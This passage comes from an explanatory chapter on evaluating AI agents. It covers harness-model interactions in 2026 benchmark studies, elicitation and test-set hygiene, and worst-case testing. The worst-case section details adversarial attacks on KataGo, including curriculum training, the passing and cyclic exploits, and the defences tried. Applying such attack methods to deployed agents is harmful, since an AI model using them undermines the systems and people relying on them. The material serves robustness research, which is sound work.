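| Model Y | 60 | 62 | 61 |
| Average | 55 | 66 | 60.5 |

Y's average score across the harnesses is one point higher than X's. Y is the better choice for a product that uses harness A, and X is better for one that uses B. X is the more capable model for someone worried about misuse, because it can reach at least 70 percent and nobody has got Y above 62.

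### Crossed designs

The table is a small *crossed design*, in which evaluators run every model in every harness on the same tasks. Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026), in *MedicalHarness*, a study of agents for clinical work, write each score from such a design as

score = μ + α + β + γ + ε

where

- μ is the average over all models and harnesses;
- α is the model effect, the model's average minus μ;
- β is the harness effect, the harness's average minus μ;
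- γ is the interaction, the part of a model–harness pair's average that μ, α and β do not account for;
- ε is the difference between one run and the pair's average.

In the example, μ is 60.5. The model effects are −0.5 for X and +0.5 for Y, and the harness effects are −5.5 for A and +5.5 for B. Without an interaction, X would score 60.5 − 0.5 − 5.5 = 54.5 in harness A. It actually scores 50, so the interaction for that pair is −4.5. The interaction is +4.5 for X in B, and the signs are reversed for Y. The interaction is easier to see as a difference between gains. Switching from A to B adds 20 points to X's score and only 2 to Y's, a difference of 18.

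Y leads by 1 point on average, but the interaction shifts that lead by 9 points in either direction, so Y leads by 10 in harness A and trails by 8 in harness B. With two models and two harnesses, the ranking flips whenever half the interaction (here 9 points) is larger than the average gap. An evaluator who used only harness A would have made a fair comparison but could not have detected the reversal.

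Studies often summarise a crossed design by squaring the effects, summing the squares over all the scores, and giving each source's share of the total. Here the sums are 1 for the model, 121 for the harness and 81 for the interaction, so the model effect accounts for 0.5 percent of the variation. The choice of model still matters, because the wrong one lowers the score by 10 points in A and 8 in B.

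Interactions are also harder to measure than single scores. If each score in the table came from a separate set of 100 tasks, its standard error would be about 5 points. The interaction combines all four scores, so its standard error would be about 10 points. Even with no real interaction, the measured interaction would be 18 points or more about 6 percent of the time by chance. Using the same tasks in every cell and running each several times reduces this noise.

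### What the harness changed in 2026 studies

Rankings of real models can also flip when the harness changes. In *When Agents Fail*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested four models in each of four general-purpose harnesses, running each task four times. The table gives average success rates, in percent, for two of the models in two of the harnesses.

| Benchmark | Harness | DeepSeek V4 Flash Preview | MiniMax M3 |
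|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench-45 (repairing software) | Codex CLI | 36.1 | 30.6 |
| SWE-bench-45 (repairing software) | OpenCode | 32.2 | 62.8 |
| LOCA-Bench (planning with long inputs) | Codex CLI | 50.7 | 87.0 |
| LOCA-Bench (planning with long inputs) | OpenCode | 31.0 | 21.0 |

On the software repairs, moving from Codex CLI to OpenCode doubled MiniMax's score and slightly lowered DeepSeek's, an interaction of 36 points. On LOCA-Bench, the same move cut MiniMax's score to a quarter of what it had been, and the ranking flipped the other way. An evaluator who finds in one crossed test that a model suits a harness therefore cannot assume that the match will hold for other kinds of task.

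Even a leading model can score very differently in two well-developed harnesses. On SWE-bench Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9 percent in SEAL, a standard harness for that benchmark, and 55.4 percent in Claude Code, Anthropic's own product. The six leading models differed by only 4.9 points in SEAL. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, take these figures from a vendor's leaderboard, so settings other than the harness may also have differed. They argue that on long tasks the harness often matters more than the choice among comparable frontier models. This claim depends largely on the models being comparable. The top models on a leaderboard are grouped together because their scores are close, so even a moderate harness effect will exceed the gaps between them.

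The cleanest evidence on general-purpose assistants comes from Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, who registered the hypotheses before collecting data. GAIA is a set of questions that require web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. Starace ran five models on 139 questions from its two easier levels, with three attempts per question, in three harnesses:

- a plain loop in which the model alternates between reasoning and acting;
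- a team of three roles, all played by the same model, in which a planner divides up the task, an actor carries it out and a rater reviews progress;
- a two-stage harness in which the model writes a plan without tools and then carries it out.

On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 56 percent in the plain loop and 84 percent with the three roles, a gap of 28 points with the same model. Those scores leave out runs that crashed because of a fault in the provider's software. Counting the crashed runs as wrong answers halves the gap to 14 points, and the true value is probably somewhere in between. Part of the gap may also come from the tools, because the plain loop had a different set, including a full web browser instead of a search function. Run-time compute does not explain the gap, since the plain loop made the most tool calls. Averaged over the five models, it made 22 per attempt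 on the harder questions, compared with 9 for the three roles and 6 for the two-stage harness.

Starace predicted that more capable models would depend less on the harness. The table shows the gap between the best and worst harness for Anthropic's three models, from smallest to largest, excluding the crashed runs.

| Model | Gap on easier questions (points) | Gap on harder questions (points) |
|---|---|---|
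| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 25 | 26 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13 | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 | 28 |

The prediction held for the easier questions and failed for the harder ones. One possible explanation is that a strong model needs little help with tasks it can do easily, but a good harness still helps a lot with tasks near the limit of the model's ability. If so, harness effects will persist as models improve, because evaluators keep moving to harder tasks. A more elaborate harness can also lower scores. Haiku scored 22.6 percent on the easier questions in the two-stage harness, clearly worse than in the other two harnesses.

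To see how often rankings survive a change of harness, Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, analysed results from 22 agent benchmarks. They estimated how well the ranking of models in one harness agrees with their ranking in another, on a scale where 1 means complete agreement. With many tasks, the measure approaches

M / (M + I)

where M is the variance of the differences between models that persist across harnesses, and I is the variance of the interaction. Estimates ran from 0.15 on Online-Mind2Web, a test of web browsing, to 0.85 on CORE-Bench Hard, which tests whether agents can reproduce published research. The estimates are rough, because most of the benchmarks had results from only two or three harnesses and many pairs were missing. The 95 percent interval for Online-Mind2Web runs from almost 0 to 0.58.

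In the same data, rankings of complete agents (fixed model–harness pairs) were much more reliable than rankings of the underlying models. On a related scale from 0 to 1, reliability was 0.94 to 0.99 for the agents and 0.15 to 0.84 for the models. If evaluators average over n harnesses, the reliability of a model ranking cannot exceed M / (M + I/n), however many tasks they use. When M and I are equal, this limit is 0.67 with two harnesses and 0.83 with five. Hardy and colleagues estimate that unlimited extra tasks would raise the reliability of model rankings by at most 0.10 on any of the benchmarks, and only from 0.148 to 0.153 on Online-Mind2Web.

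Two harnesses can also give a model the same total score while helping it on different tasks. Hardy and colleagues found that this task-by-task variation is probably larger between harnesses than between models. This matters for estimating the strongest agent. If a model solves 50 of 100 tasks in each of two harnesses, 30 of them in both, someone who can try both harnesses and recognise a success solves 70.

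### Why some studies find almost no harness effect

Other results suggest that a simple harness is nearly as good as an elaborate one. In Starace's experiment, GPT-5.5's best and worst harnesses differed by only 4 points on the easier questions and 6 on the harder ones. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) report more than 25,000 trials of agents on scientific tasks such as identifying a molecule from its spectrum. In their statistical model, the AI models' reasoning ability accounted for 41.4 percent of the explained variation and the harness for 1.5 percent. They conclude that improving the harness cannot repair the agents' poor scientific reasoning.

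Much of the disagreement comes from which models and harnesses each study included. Ríos-García and colleagues compared two similar harnesses, both simple loops that pass tool calls and results back and forth. Their three models ranged widely in ability, from GPT-4o, released in 2024, to Claude Sonnet 4.5. Including models of very different ability makes the harness's share of the variation in scores small, even if its effect on each model is large. Suppose we add a weak model Z to the earlier example, scoring 10 in harness A and 12 in B. The model effect now accounts for 94 percent of the variation, up from 0.5 percent, and the harness and interaction together account for 6 percent. Yet X still gains 20 points from switching harness, and the ranking of X and Y still reverses.

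Studies with a wider mix of harnesses give intermediate figures. Wang, Zhao and Ding ran five open-weight models in five harnesses, including Claude Code and Codex, on 107 medical tasks with three runs each. The harness and its interaction with the model accounted for about a quarter of the variation in scores. *Doc2Harness* (2026) cites results from the coding benchmark Claw-SWE-Bench in which changing the harness shifted scores by 27.4 points and changing the model shifted them by 29.4. Because these figures depend on which models and harnesses are tested, an evaluator should report the gain from switching harness separately for each model.

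The harness's effect also depends on the task. In the crossed study of general-purpose harnesses, the scores of a small model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, differed by less than 3 points across the four harnesses on Terminal-Bench 2, a set of command-line tasks, but by 28 points on LOCA-Bench. This is probably because LOCA-Bench's long inputs force the harness to choose what the model sees, whereas a command line gives every agent much the same view. In Wang, Zhao and Ding's medical tasks, harnesses usually differed more in how often the agent produced an answer at all than in its accuracy on questions that were answered in every harness. A harness effect is therefore likely to be small when the agent reaches a usable answer in every harness.

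Models can also score alike because the harness does the difficult work. ComtradeBench asks an agent to collect trade records from an unreliable data service. In its original harness, fixed code retried failed requests, removed duplicates, fetched every page and submitted the result. Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026), in *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, found that two frontier models both scored 97.5 out of 100 in this harness, while a script with no language model scored 96.8. The scoring program contributed to the similar scores because it checked the submission's format but not whether the records were correct. When the researchers left those steps to the models and compared the submitted records with the true ones, eight models' scores ranged from 0 to 0.974 out of 1. Changing only the harness or only the scoring program did not separate the models.

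The original test was useless for comparing models, though someone buying a tool to collect records needn't care whether the code or the model does the work, as long as the records are right. Before crediting a high score to a model, any evaluator can easily run a script without a language model through the same harness to see whether it scores as well.

### Crediting one part of a harness

A crossed design can show that one harness is better than another, but not which feature makes the difference. Switching off one feature at a time can identify that feature, but only with a suitable control. For example, removing a plan from a prompt also shortens the prompt, so either change could affect performance.

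In *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?*, Zhang, Xu and Chen (2026) gave customer-service agents either a plan written in advance for the task or an equally long set of shuffled words from the company's policy. Success was 7.2 points higher with the plans (90 percent interval 1.2 to 13.4), so the gain came from their content. But whoever wrote the plans already knew the tasks, so a harness that makes the model write its own plans may raise success by less.

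The same study added a verifier, a final check in which the model reviews the recent conversation and accepts or rejects the result. The verifier rejected 83 of 137 wrong results and 16 of 92 correct ones. Because it ran after the agent had finished acting, it could not change how many tasks the agent completed. It would therefore look worthless if only completed tasks were counted, but a shop that pays for every wrong refund might value it more than the plan.

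### Models trained in one harness

Some interactions originate in training, because developers often fine-tune a model on recordings of agents working in one harness, and the model learns that harness's conventions along with the task. In *DCAS*, Thangarajah, Chen and Hassan (2026) tested open models in four coding harnesses on 500 real software issues. Two of the fine-tuned models had been trained on recordings made in OpenHands. The table shows the percentage of issues solved by these two and by the models they started from.

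| Model | OpenHands | Claude Code | OpenCode | mini-swe-agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 29.0 | 23.2 | 18.4 | 8.0 |
| SWE-Lego, fine-tuned from it | 52.6 | 44.2 | 8.4 | 37.6 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 25.2 | 26.8 | 27.6 | 14.0 |
| Nebius-SWE-Rebench, fine-tuned from it | 49.7 | 46.0 | 35.8 | 20.4 |

Fine-tuning widened the spread in scores between harnesses from 21 to 44 points for the first pair of models and from 14 to 29 for the second. Thangarajah and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning caused the divergence and attribute it largely to planning habits. The table supports this less clearly when the losses are measured as proportions. Qwen3-32B kept only 28 percent of its OpenHands score in mini-swe-agent, a harness of about 100 lines, while the fine-tuned SWE-Lego kept 71 percent. Fine-tuning also raised the score in seven of the eight comparisons, so most of what the models learned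 carried over. The exception is SWE-Lego in OpenCode, where the harness could not parse the model's commands and most runs contained no usable action. An evaluator who saw only its score of 8.4 percent might conclude that the model cannot repair software, when a small program to translate its commands could probably recover much of its ability.

Running each model in its own developer's harness would suit a test of deployed agents, but it would confound any comparison of models. *Harness-Bench* (2026) cites a finding from another benchmark that proprietary models do best in their own developers' harnesses, but the developer's harness is not always the best. On LOCA-Bench, MiniMax M3 scored 87.0 in Codex CLI, a harness made by OpenAI, while OpenAI's own GPT-5.5 scored 76.0.

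### Eliciting the strongest agent without tuning to the test

Estimating the strongest agent requires *elicitation*, in which evaluators try different prompts, tools and harnesses and keep what works to get the best performance from a model. Starace cites a 2025 study by Pimpale and colleagues in which Claude Sonnet 3.5 solved 33 percent of a set of software tasks with little elicitation and 62.2 percent with more. AISI summarizes the research as showing that elicitation can improve performance as much as training a model with five to twenty times the compute.

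Tuning a harness on the test tasks can inflate its score. Suppose an evaluator tries ten harness variants on 72 tasks, and each variant has a true success rate of 50 percent. Each measured score has a standard error of 5.9 points. If the errors are independent, the highest of the ten scores will be about 9 points too high on average, which is nearly the gap between the two harnesses on SWE-bench Pro.

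AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* (July 2025) summarises a checklist meant to prevent this and other errors. Researchers choose a baseline and a type of analysis, run a pilot study, and keep the test data out of the tuning. They look for and fix egregious failures, check that the model is using its tools properly, and try the prompting techniques that might help. They also report the changes that did not work, so colleagues do not repeat them.

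The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from a group of ten members that includes the UK and the US, adds a rule for dividing up the tasks. It was written mainly for question-and-answer tests, but the logic applies equally to agents. Evaluators should split the tasks into three sets that do not overlap:

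1. an exploratory set of 2 to 5 tasks, for trying things by hand and reading what the model does;
2. a tuning set of 70 to 80 percent of the tasks, for comparing prompts, settings and harnesses;
3. an evaluation set of 20 to 30 percent, which evaluators use only after they have finished tuning.

The percentages are rules of thumb, and with few tasks they make the final result imprecise. From 100 tasks, an evaluator might use 4 for exploring, 72 for tuning and 24 for the evaluation. A success rate near 50 percent on 24 tasks has a standard error of about 10 points. The estimate is no longer biased by the selection, but it is too noisy to detect a gain of 5 points. Running the baseline on the same 24 tasks helps because differences in task difficulty then largely cancel out, but collecting more tasks helps more.

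If an evaluator fixes the harness in response to failures in the final evaluation and runs it again, the evaluation set becomes a second tuning set. The evaluator can reasonably make an exception for faults that are unrelated to the model's ability and that anyone would fix, such as a harness that cuts off the instructions or rejects valid commands. The evaluator should write down in advance which faults qualify, rerun every affected task, including any the agent passed, and report the score before and after the fix.

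Comparing the strongest agents built from two models also requires putting similar effort into tuning each. Starace notes that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning harnesses for two of the models in its study of time horizons and less on the others. Such differences in effort can be mistaken for differences between models. The Network recommends grading all models identically but letting prompts and settings vary when the aim is to find out what each model can do.

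The amount of elicitation needed depends on whom the evaluator is worried about. AISI varies the effort to represent attackers with different skills, knowledge and computing resources. A score after two days of prompt-writing may fairly estimate what an amateur could achieve, but it is only a lower bound for a well-funded team. Recording the score on the tuning set after each round of changes helps a reader judge how loose that bound is, much as the slope of a compute curve at the cap does.

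## Worst-case testing with trained opponents

Elicitation aims to find an agent's best performance, but an evaluator may also need to know how badly the agent does when someone is trying to make it fail. Average scores are a poor guide to that because they weight each situation by how often it comes up, whereas an attacker can steer every game into a situation the agent handles badly. Most of the evidence comes from two-player games, where the worst case has an exact definition and evaluators can train an opponent to look for it.

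### Exploitability

The *best response* to an agent is the strategy that does best against that particular agent, even if it would do badly against anyone else. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, an agent's *exploitability* is

max over σ of u(σ, A) − v

where

- A is the deployed agent;
- σ is a strategy that the opponent could use;
- u(σ, A) is the opponent's average result when it plays σ against A;
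- v is the opponent's average result when both sides play perfectly.

A perfect agent has an exploitability of 0, because no opponent can average more than v against it.

In rock-paper-scissors, with 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw, a perfect player chooses each move a third of the time, and v is 0. If an agent plays rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each, an opponent who always plays paper wins half the rounds, loses a quarter and draws a quarter, for an average of +0.25. An opponent who always plays rock averages 0, and one who always plays scissors averages −0.25, so the agent's exploitability is 0.25.

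Ordinary opponents may never reveal this flaw. Against people who choose at random, the agent averages 0, the same as a perfect player. Against people who play scissors half the time and rock and paper a quarter of the time each, the agent averages +0.06 while the perfect player still averages 0, so a league table would rank the flawed agent higher.

In Go, nobody knows the value v of the full-board game under perfect play, but v cancels out when the agent plays both colours equally often, because any advantage for Black is an equal disadvantage for White. If wins count 1 and losses −1, and an opponent wins a share w of its games, the agent's exploitability is at least 2w − 1. For an opponent that wins 97 percent of its games, that is at least 0.94 out of a possible 1. An opponent that wins half its games or fewer gives no information by this measure, because exploitability is never negative.

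Rare weaknesses are even easier to miss in a complex game than in rock-paper-scissors. A test of ordinary games can miss a kind of position that the agent always loses, just as a small sample of a language model's answers can miss a rare harmful one. Training by self-play leaves the same gap, because the agent learns mostly from positions that its own style of play produces. KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, came out in 2019, and many professionals have practised with it. Yet *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) reports weaknesses in KataGo that, to the researchers' knowledge, nobody had exploited before.

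### Approximating the best response

Computing exploitability exactly can require going through the whole game tree. Poker researchers did this for a two-player game with fixed bet sizes and about 10^14 decision points, but Go has about 10^170. In *Approximate Exploitability*, Timbers, Bard and colleagues (2022) train an opponent instead. They freeze the strategy of the agent under test, which makes that agent part of the opponent's environment, so ordinary reinforcement learning can look for the best way to beat it.

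The opponent is an AlphaZero-style program. At positions where the frozen agent is to move, the opponent's search follows a move from the frozen agent's policy instead of applying the usual selection rule.

AlphaZero's search models the other side as looking for its strongest move. The trained opponent's search can find lines of play that work only because the frozen agent will answer them badly. In games with hidden cards, it also uses Bayes' rule to estimate which hands the agent may hold, given the moves so far.

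Any opponent found this way gives a lower bound on exploitability, because the true best response does at least as well. Timbers and colleagues checked how close this bound is to the true value in games small enough to solve exactly. Against agents that had partly learned perfect play, their trained opponent achieved 95 to 99.9 percent of the maximum.

The bound can be much looser in large games. Against a rebuilt version of Slumbot, a strong poker program, the trained opponent won 1,259 thousandths of a big blind (the larger forced bet) per hand. An older method designed for poker had won between 522 and 4,020 against the original, depending on which bets it could make and when. If the two versions of Slumbot are about equally exploitable, the trained opponent won less than a third of what the older method had shown was possible.

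In Go, Timbers and colleagues tested two agents whose value functions were trained differently. One beat the other in about 77 percent of their games, but a trained opponent won roughly 40 percent of its games against the stronger agent and 20 percent against the weaker. A developer who chose by head-to-head results would have picked the agent that was easier to attack. The evidence is weak, though, because the opponent won less than half its games against either agent, and the gap may partly reflect how quickly it learned.

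Changing the training schedule made a much larger difference. Timbers and colleagues first trained the opponent against an agent using a single visit per move, then raised the number of visits in steps to 800. With this *curriculum*, the opponent won around 90 percent of its games. Wang and colleagues read the published learning curve as showing a win rate of 90 percent against the agent without search and 65 percent against the agent with 800 visits. They also estimated that the agent with 800 visits played at a level somewhere between that of the world's top 300 players and slightly above the best human, so it remained unclear whether a clearly superhuman agent would be vulnerable.

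### The attack on KataGo

Wang and colleagues chose KataGo, which works like AlphaZero, partly because its strength is easier to establish. They estimated its strength on the scale of a website that rates professional players, where the top-rated human had 3,845 points at the time.

- Without search, KataGo's policy rates about 2,740, the level of a weak professional.
- At 8 visits per move, KataGo rates about 3,060, within the world's top 500.
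- At 512 visits, it rates about 4,500, which would give the best human roughly a 2 percent chance of winning a game.

KataGo overtakes the best humans at around 64 to 128 visits. These estimates rely on a chain of matches between programs to link KataGo to human players, and on ratings carrying over from one match to the next.

The attackers had *grey-box* access, meaning they could run KataGo's network on any position but could not read its weights or compute gradients through it. Their adversary searched with 600 visits per move, using a network that needed about 1/48 as much compute to run as KataGo's largest. The adversary learned only from its own moves in games against frozen copies of KataGo.

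The curriculum for the strongest adversary began with an early, weak KataGo network playing without search, and moved on to a stronger one whenever the adversary won more than half its games. Once the adversary could beat the latest network playing without search, Wang and colleagues gave KataGo 2 visits, then 4, then 8, and eventually 131,072. From 2 visits onwards, the adversary had to win three-quarters of its games to advance.

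The adversary's search also had to predict KataGo's replies, and Wang and colleagues built two main versions. The first uses KataGo's policy without search, which takes one network query per predicted move. This predicts KataGo exactly when KataGo plays without search, but underestimates its strength when it searches. The second runs KataGo's own search every time KataGo is to move in the adversary's tree. With 600 visits for the adversary and 4,096 for KataGo, choosing one move could take about 2.5 million network evaluations.

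Wang and colleagues therefore used the lower-compute version for most of their results, even against KataGo with search. A partial simulation might be a good compromise. They found five positions where the lower-compute version had made a mistake that lost a won game against KataGo with a million visits. Simulating 100 KataGo visits per predicted move corrected three of the five mistakes and took about 60,000 extra evaluations per move, or 6 percent of KataGo's own number. Correcting all five took 100,000 simulated visits per predicted move.

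### Two weaknesses, with and without search

The first adversary won by getting KataGo to pass too early. A game of Go ends when both players pass. Human players then agree which stones can't be saved and remove them, but the computer rules used here score the board largely as it stands, so a few hopeless stones can cancel a large territory. The adversary secured a small area, left stones scattered elsewhere and waited for KataGo to pass. In a sample of 250 games, KataGo's policy without search passed and lost in 247. After its last move, the network typically predicted a win by about 135 points, although KataGo was one move from losing by 86.

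*Adversarial policies in Go*, the project's website, reports that the passing attack stops working once KataGo searches even a little. Wang and colleagues then added a rule that prevented KataGo from passing while it still had useful moves, and the passing adversary lost every game against this version. Training a new adversary against the patched KataGo produced the cyclic attack.

In the cyclic attack, the adversary builds a small group of stones and lets KataGo surround it with a ring. The adversary then slowly surrounds the ring from outside to capture it, since a group is captured when it has no empty points next to it. KataGo badly misjudges whether a ring is in danger, and its estimate of its winning chances usually stays above 99 percent until shortly before the capture, often until one move before. Beginners can see the threat, and an expert on the team judged that someone who had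 played for a few months might find the moves that save the ring.

The table shows how often each adversary won.

| KataGo's visits per move | Passing adversary | Cyclic adversary |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (policy alone) | 99.9% | 100% |
| 8 | 15% (88% when simulating KataGo's search) | – |
| 16 | 8% when simulating KataGo's search | – |
| 32 | about 0% | – |
| 4,096 | – | 95.7% |
| 1 million | – | 82% |
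| 10 million | – | 72% |

The cyclic figures up to 4,096 visits are for the patched KataGo, but the patch made little difference. Without it, the adversary won 97.3 percent of its games at 4,096 visits. The last two rows are based on only 50 games each, so the true rate at 10 million visits could plausibly be anywhere from 58 to 84 percent, and the drop from 82 percent may be chance. Ten million visits takes over an hour per move on good consumer hardware.

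Testing only the policy would have shown two adversaries that won almost every game, but not that a few visits would stop one of them while no practical number would stop the other. The difference probably comes from how soon the mistake is punished. When KataGo passes, the adversary can end the game by passing too, so the search gets the exact result from the rules instead of an estimate from the value function. In the cyclic attack, several moves separate the fatal mistake from the capture, and the value function misjudges the positions in between, so more visits help only when the search reaches the capture.

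Wang and colleagues identified the last move at which KataGo could still have saved each game. The capture came an average of 6.4 moves after that point in 25 games that KataGo lost with less search, and 8.4 moves after it in 25 games that KataGo lost with 10 million visits. The adversary had apparently learned to set deeper traps for stronger searches. In ten positions where KataGo had chosen a losing move with 1,600 visits, it found a winning move in eight when given 500,000 visits. But in five positions taken from losses at a million visits, KataGo still chose a losing move with a billion visits.

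The cyclic adversary plays badly against other opponents, losing to amateurs and reaching only about 17 kyu, a beginner's rank, on a public Go server. KataGo beats amateurs, amateurs beat the adversary, and the adversary beats KataGo, so giving each player a single rating cannot predict all three results.

People can use the attack too. Kellin Pelrine, a strong player on the team, learned it from the adversary's games and won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program then playing on the server, without help from an algorithm. Pelrine also won after giving that program nine free moves at the start. Timbers and colleagues suggest that worst-case results may matter less when attackers have little access to an agent. That is only partly reassuring here, because Pelrine needed no access to the target's network. The adversary won 6 percent of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5 percent against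 ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs it had never trained against.

### Is beating the policy the same as beating the agent?

*Adversarial Policies Beat Professional-Level Go AIs*, the paper's first version, came out in 2022, before the cyclic attack. It reported that the passing trick won over 99 percent of games against KataGo without search, and over 50 percent when KataGo had enough search to be nearly superhuman.

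In a Reddit thread about the paper, a reader argued that beating KataGo's policy network doesn't show that the whole system is vulnerable, or that a policy designed to act alone would be, and asked for evaluation of systems "as they are actually used". The objection has force because KataGo's policy is designed to propose moves for a search to check. Adam Gleave, one of the researchers, replied that much of the field was scaling up neural networks without search, and that it was tempting to assume a network with human-level average performance would also be as robust as a human.

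Gleave's reply gives a good reason to study bare networks, but the reader was right about KataGo as people use it. David Wu, KataGo's creator, could reproduce the policy's mistake but found that a tiny amount of search removed it. The paper's early figures don't fit Wu's finding well. A later abstract raised the win rate with search to over 80 percent, at 64 visits, but the final version found that the passing adversary could not beat KataGo at 32 visits or more. The adversaries may have differed in their training or settings.

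Another objection, made in the LessWrong post *Adversarial policies beat professional level Go AIs*, was that the attack exploited technicalities of computer scoring, and that KataGo would have won under the rules people use. (The post's author later called the situation less clear-cut.) Wang and colleagues answer that KataGo had trained on the computer rules more than on any other set, and that they had switched off the options that make it pass like a human. KataGo therefore lost under rules it had trained for, but the attack would have mattered little to a customer who plays only by human rules.

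The cyclic attack answers both objections because it wins by capturing stones, which counts under any rules, and it works against the complete program. The paper's January 2023 version reported wins in over 77 percent of games against KataGo with superhuman search, and the final version reported over 97 percent. The critics' demand to test the whole agent strengthened the case against KataGo, because it led to a flaw that users could not avoid by using search, whereas they would rarely have encountered the earlier one.

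### Defences

In December 2022, Wu began training KataGo against the cyclic attack by starting about 0.08 percent of its self-play games from positions where the attack was under way. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games against an updated network that used only 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the updated networks, and it won 47 percent of games at 4,096 visits.

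Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2025), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested whether stronger defences would hold. They examined KataGo networks with at least twice as much of this training, and built two defended agents. For one, they alternated for nine rounds between training an adversary and training KataGo to beat it. In each round, 18 percent of KataGo's games were against the latest adversary and the rest were self-play.

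The other defence used a different kind of network. KataGo's convolutional network builds up its representation of the board from small neighbourhoods, which might make it hard to recognise that a large ring is a single group. To test whether this was the cause, Tseng and colleagues trained a new program from scratch with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. They estimate that it matches top human players at 32,768 visits.

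They then trained new adversaries against each.

| Defended agent | New adversary | Agent's visits | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | "gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | cyclic, with a larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | ninth-round adversary, cyclic | 65,536 | 42% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | separately trained, cyclic | 512 | 81% |
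| KataGo after nine rounds | separately trained, cyclic | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | cyclic | 65,536 | 78% |

Every defended agent lost often to some new adversary, usually through a variation on the ring. One exception is the gift attack, in which KataGo gives away two stones, apparently because it predicts that it can take one back. The rule against repeating an earlier position forbids the recapture, and a group of the adversary's stones that had seemed dead survives. KataGo makes this mistake even though its network receives an input that marks such forbidden moves.

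The transformer's result makes convolution an unlikely cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, because an agent that plays only copies of itself never faces an opponent that can exploit their shared blind spots.

The defences did make attacks harder. The adversary trained separately against the nine-round agent won over 60 percent of games at 256 visits after 500 GPU-days, but reaching 1,024 visits took slightly more than four times as much compute, mostly because each training game required more of it. For this agent, the compute needed for an attack grew roughly in proportion to the amount of search. However, an attacker needs that compute only once, for training, while KataGo's owners have to run the extra search in every game.

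Training an agent to resist a known attack takes little compute. In the nine-round training, finding attacks took 18 times as much compute as learning to resist them. Even so, the ninth-round adversary took only 26 percent of the compute used to train the agent it attacked, including KataGo's original training, and the separately trained adversary took less than 5 percent.

### What a trained opponent proves

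An opponent that wins most of its games against an agent is proof that a strategy exists that beats that network with that search budget. This holds regardless of how the attackers found the opponent, how much access they had or whether their search modelled KataGo accurately. By the formula above, a 95.7 percent win rate at 4,096 visits means that KataGo's exploitability at that budget is at least 0.91. The 42 percent win rate against the nine-round agent gives no such lower bound, but it is still alarming because a bad player should almost never beat a superhuman one.

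An adversary's success against one version of an agent doesn't prove that other versions are equally vulnerable. Wang and colleagues found that an adversary trained against the latest KataGo network did worse against an older, weaker one, and that an adversary trained against the older network did worse against the latest. An evaluator should therefore train the adversary against the exact version that people will use, with its planner running, and plot how often the adversary wins as the agent's number of search visits changes.

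Failing to find a winning opponent proves much less than finding one. The original adversary won none of its 50 games against the updated KataGo, which implies with 95 percent confidence that its true win rate was below about 6 percent. This bound applies only to that adversary, and further training produced one that won 47 percent of its games even though KataGo was using far more search.

A single failed attack can make an agent look safer than it is. Against the nine-round agent, the separately trained adversary won only 4 percent of games at 4,096 visits and stopped improving after about 1,400 GPU-days. From that result alone, Tseng and colleagues might have concluded that a few thousand visits made the agent safe, but the ninth-round adversary won 42 percent of games at 65,536 visits. Three agents from earlier rounds had also looked robust because the adversaries trained against them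 had stopped improving, and the ninth-round adversary beat those agents too.

Several runs from different starting points are therefore better evidence than one long run. Tseng and colleagues found the gift attack by starting some runs from an early adversary that had not yet learned the cyclic attack. Patching a known weakness before the next run also helps. The cyclic attack itself was found after KataGo was barred from passing early. But a patch can add new weaknesses. Because the patched KataGo could not pass when passing was best, another adversary learned to set up positions where any move KataGo made would lose stones.

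If every attack fails, the evaluator can report how much compute the attacks used, what access the attackers had and how much search the agent used. This supports the claim that beating the agent takes more than a certain amount of compute, which may be enough if no likely attacker has that much. A guarantee would require computing the exact best response. Researchers have compared KataGo with an exact solver on small problems, but solving the full board is infeasible.

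Outside games, an evaluator also has to decide what the opponent may do. A driver determined to crash into a car will sometimes succeed against any driving planner, so every planner would fail a test with an unrestricted adversary, and the evaluator would learn little about which is safest. Limiting the adversary to behaviour that real drivers show makes the test more useful, but the result is then a worst case only among the behaviours the evaluator allowed.

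## Checking the steps of the search

A match against a trained opponent can show that an agent loses, but not which step of its planning went wrong. To help find that step, an evaluator can check the planner's records. When an AlphaZero-style program picks a move, its search tree holds the positions it considered, the value it gave each one and the number of visits each move received. Comparing those entries with known facts about the game can expose a false prediction that did not stop the agent from picking a good action but could decide the game in another position.

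### Rules for search trees

*Identifying Reasoning Flaws in Planning-Based RL Using Tree Explanations* (Lam, Lin and colleagues, 2021) tested whether people could find such errors by reading the search trees. The agent plays Tug of War, a strategy game built on StarCraft II. Every 30 seconds, each player buys buildings that produce troops in the top or bottom lane. The troops attack the enemy's base in that lane, and the first player to destroy a base wins. The agent searches two decisions ahead by minimax, using a world model that predicts the state of the game 30 seconds later, a value function, and a learned ranking that decides which actions to consider.

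Five of the agent's developers and designers spent about four hours on games that the agent had lost, looking mainly at moments just before its estimated chance of winning dropped. In one search tree, the world model predicted that a damaged base would regain health, which the game never allows. In another, it predicted troops that no building could have produced. Each decision creates a tree with thousands of predictions, so people can read only a small fraction of them.

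*Beyond Value* (Lam, Tabatabai and colleagues, 2022) replaced most of the reading with database queries. It adapted CheckList, a method in which testers of language software write templates that generate many sentences with known right answers. The version for planning agents has four steps.

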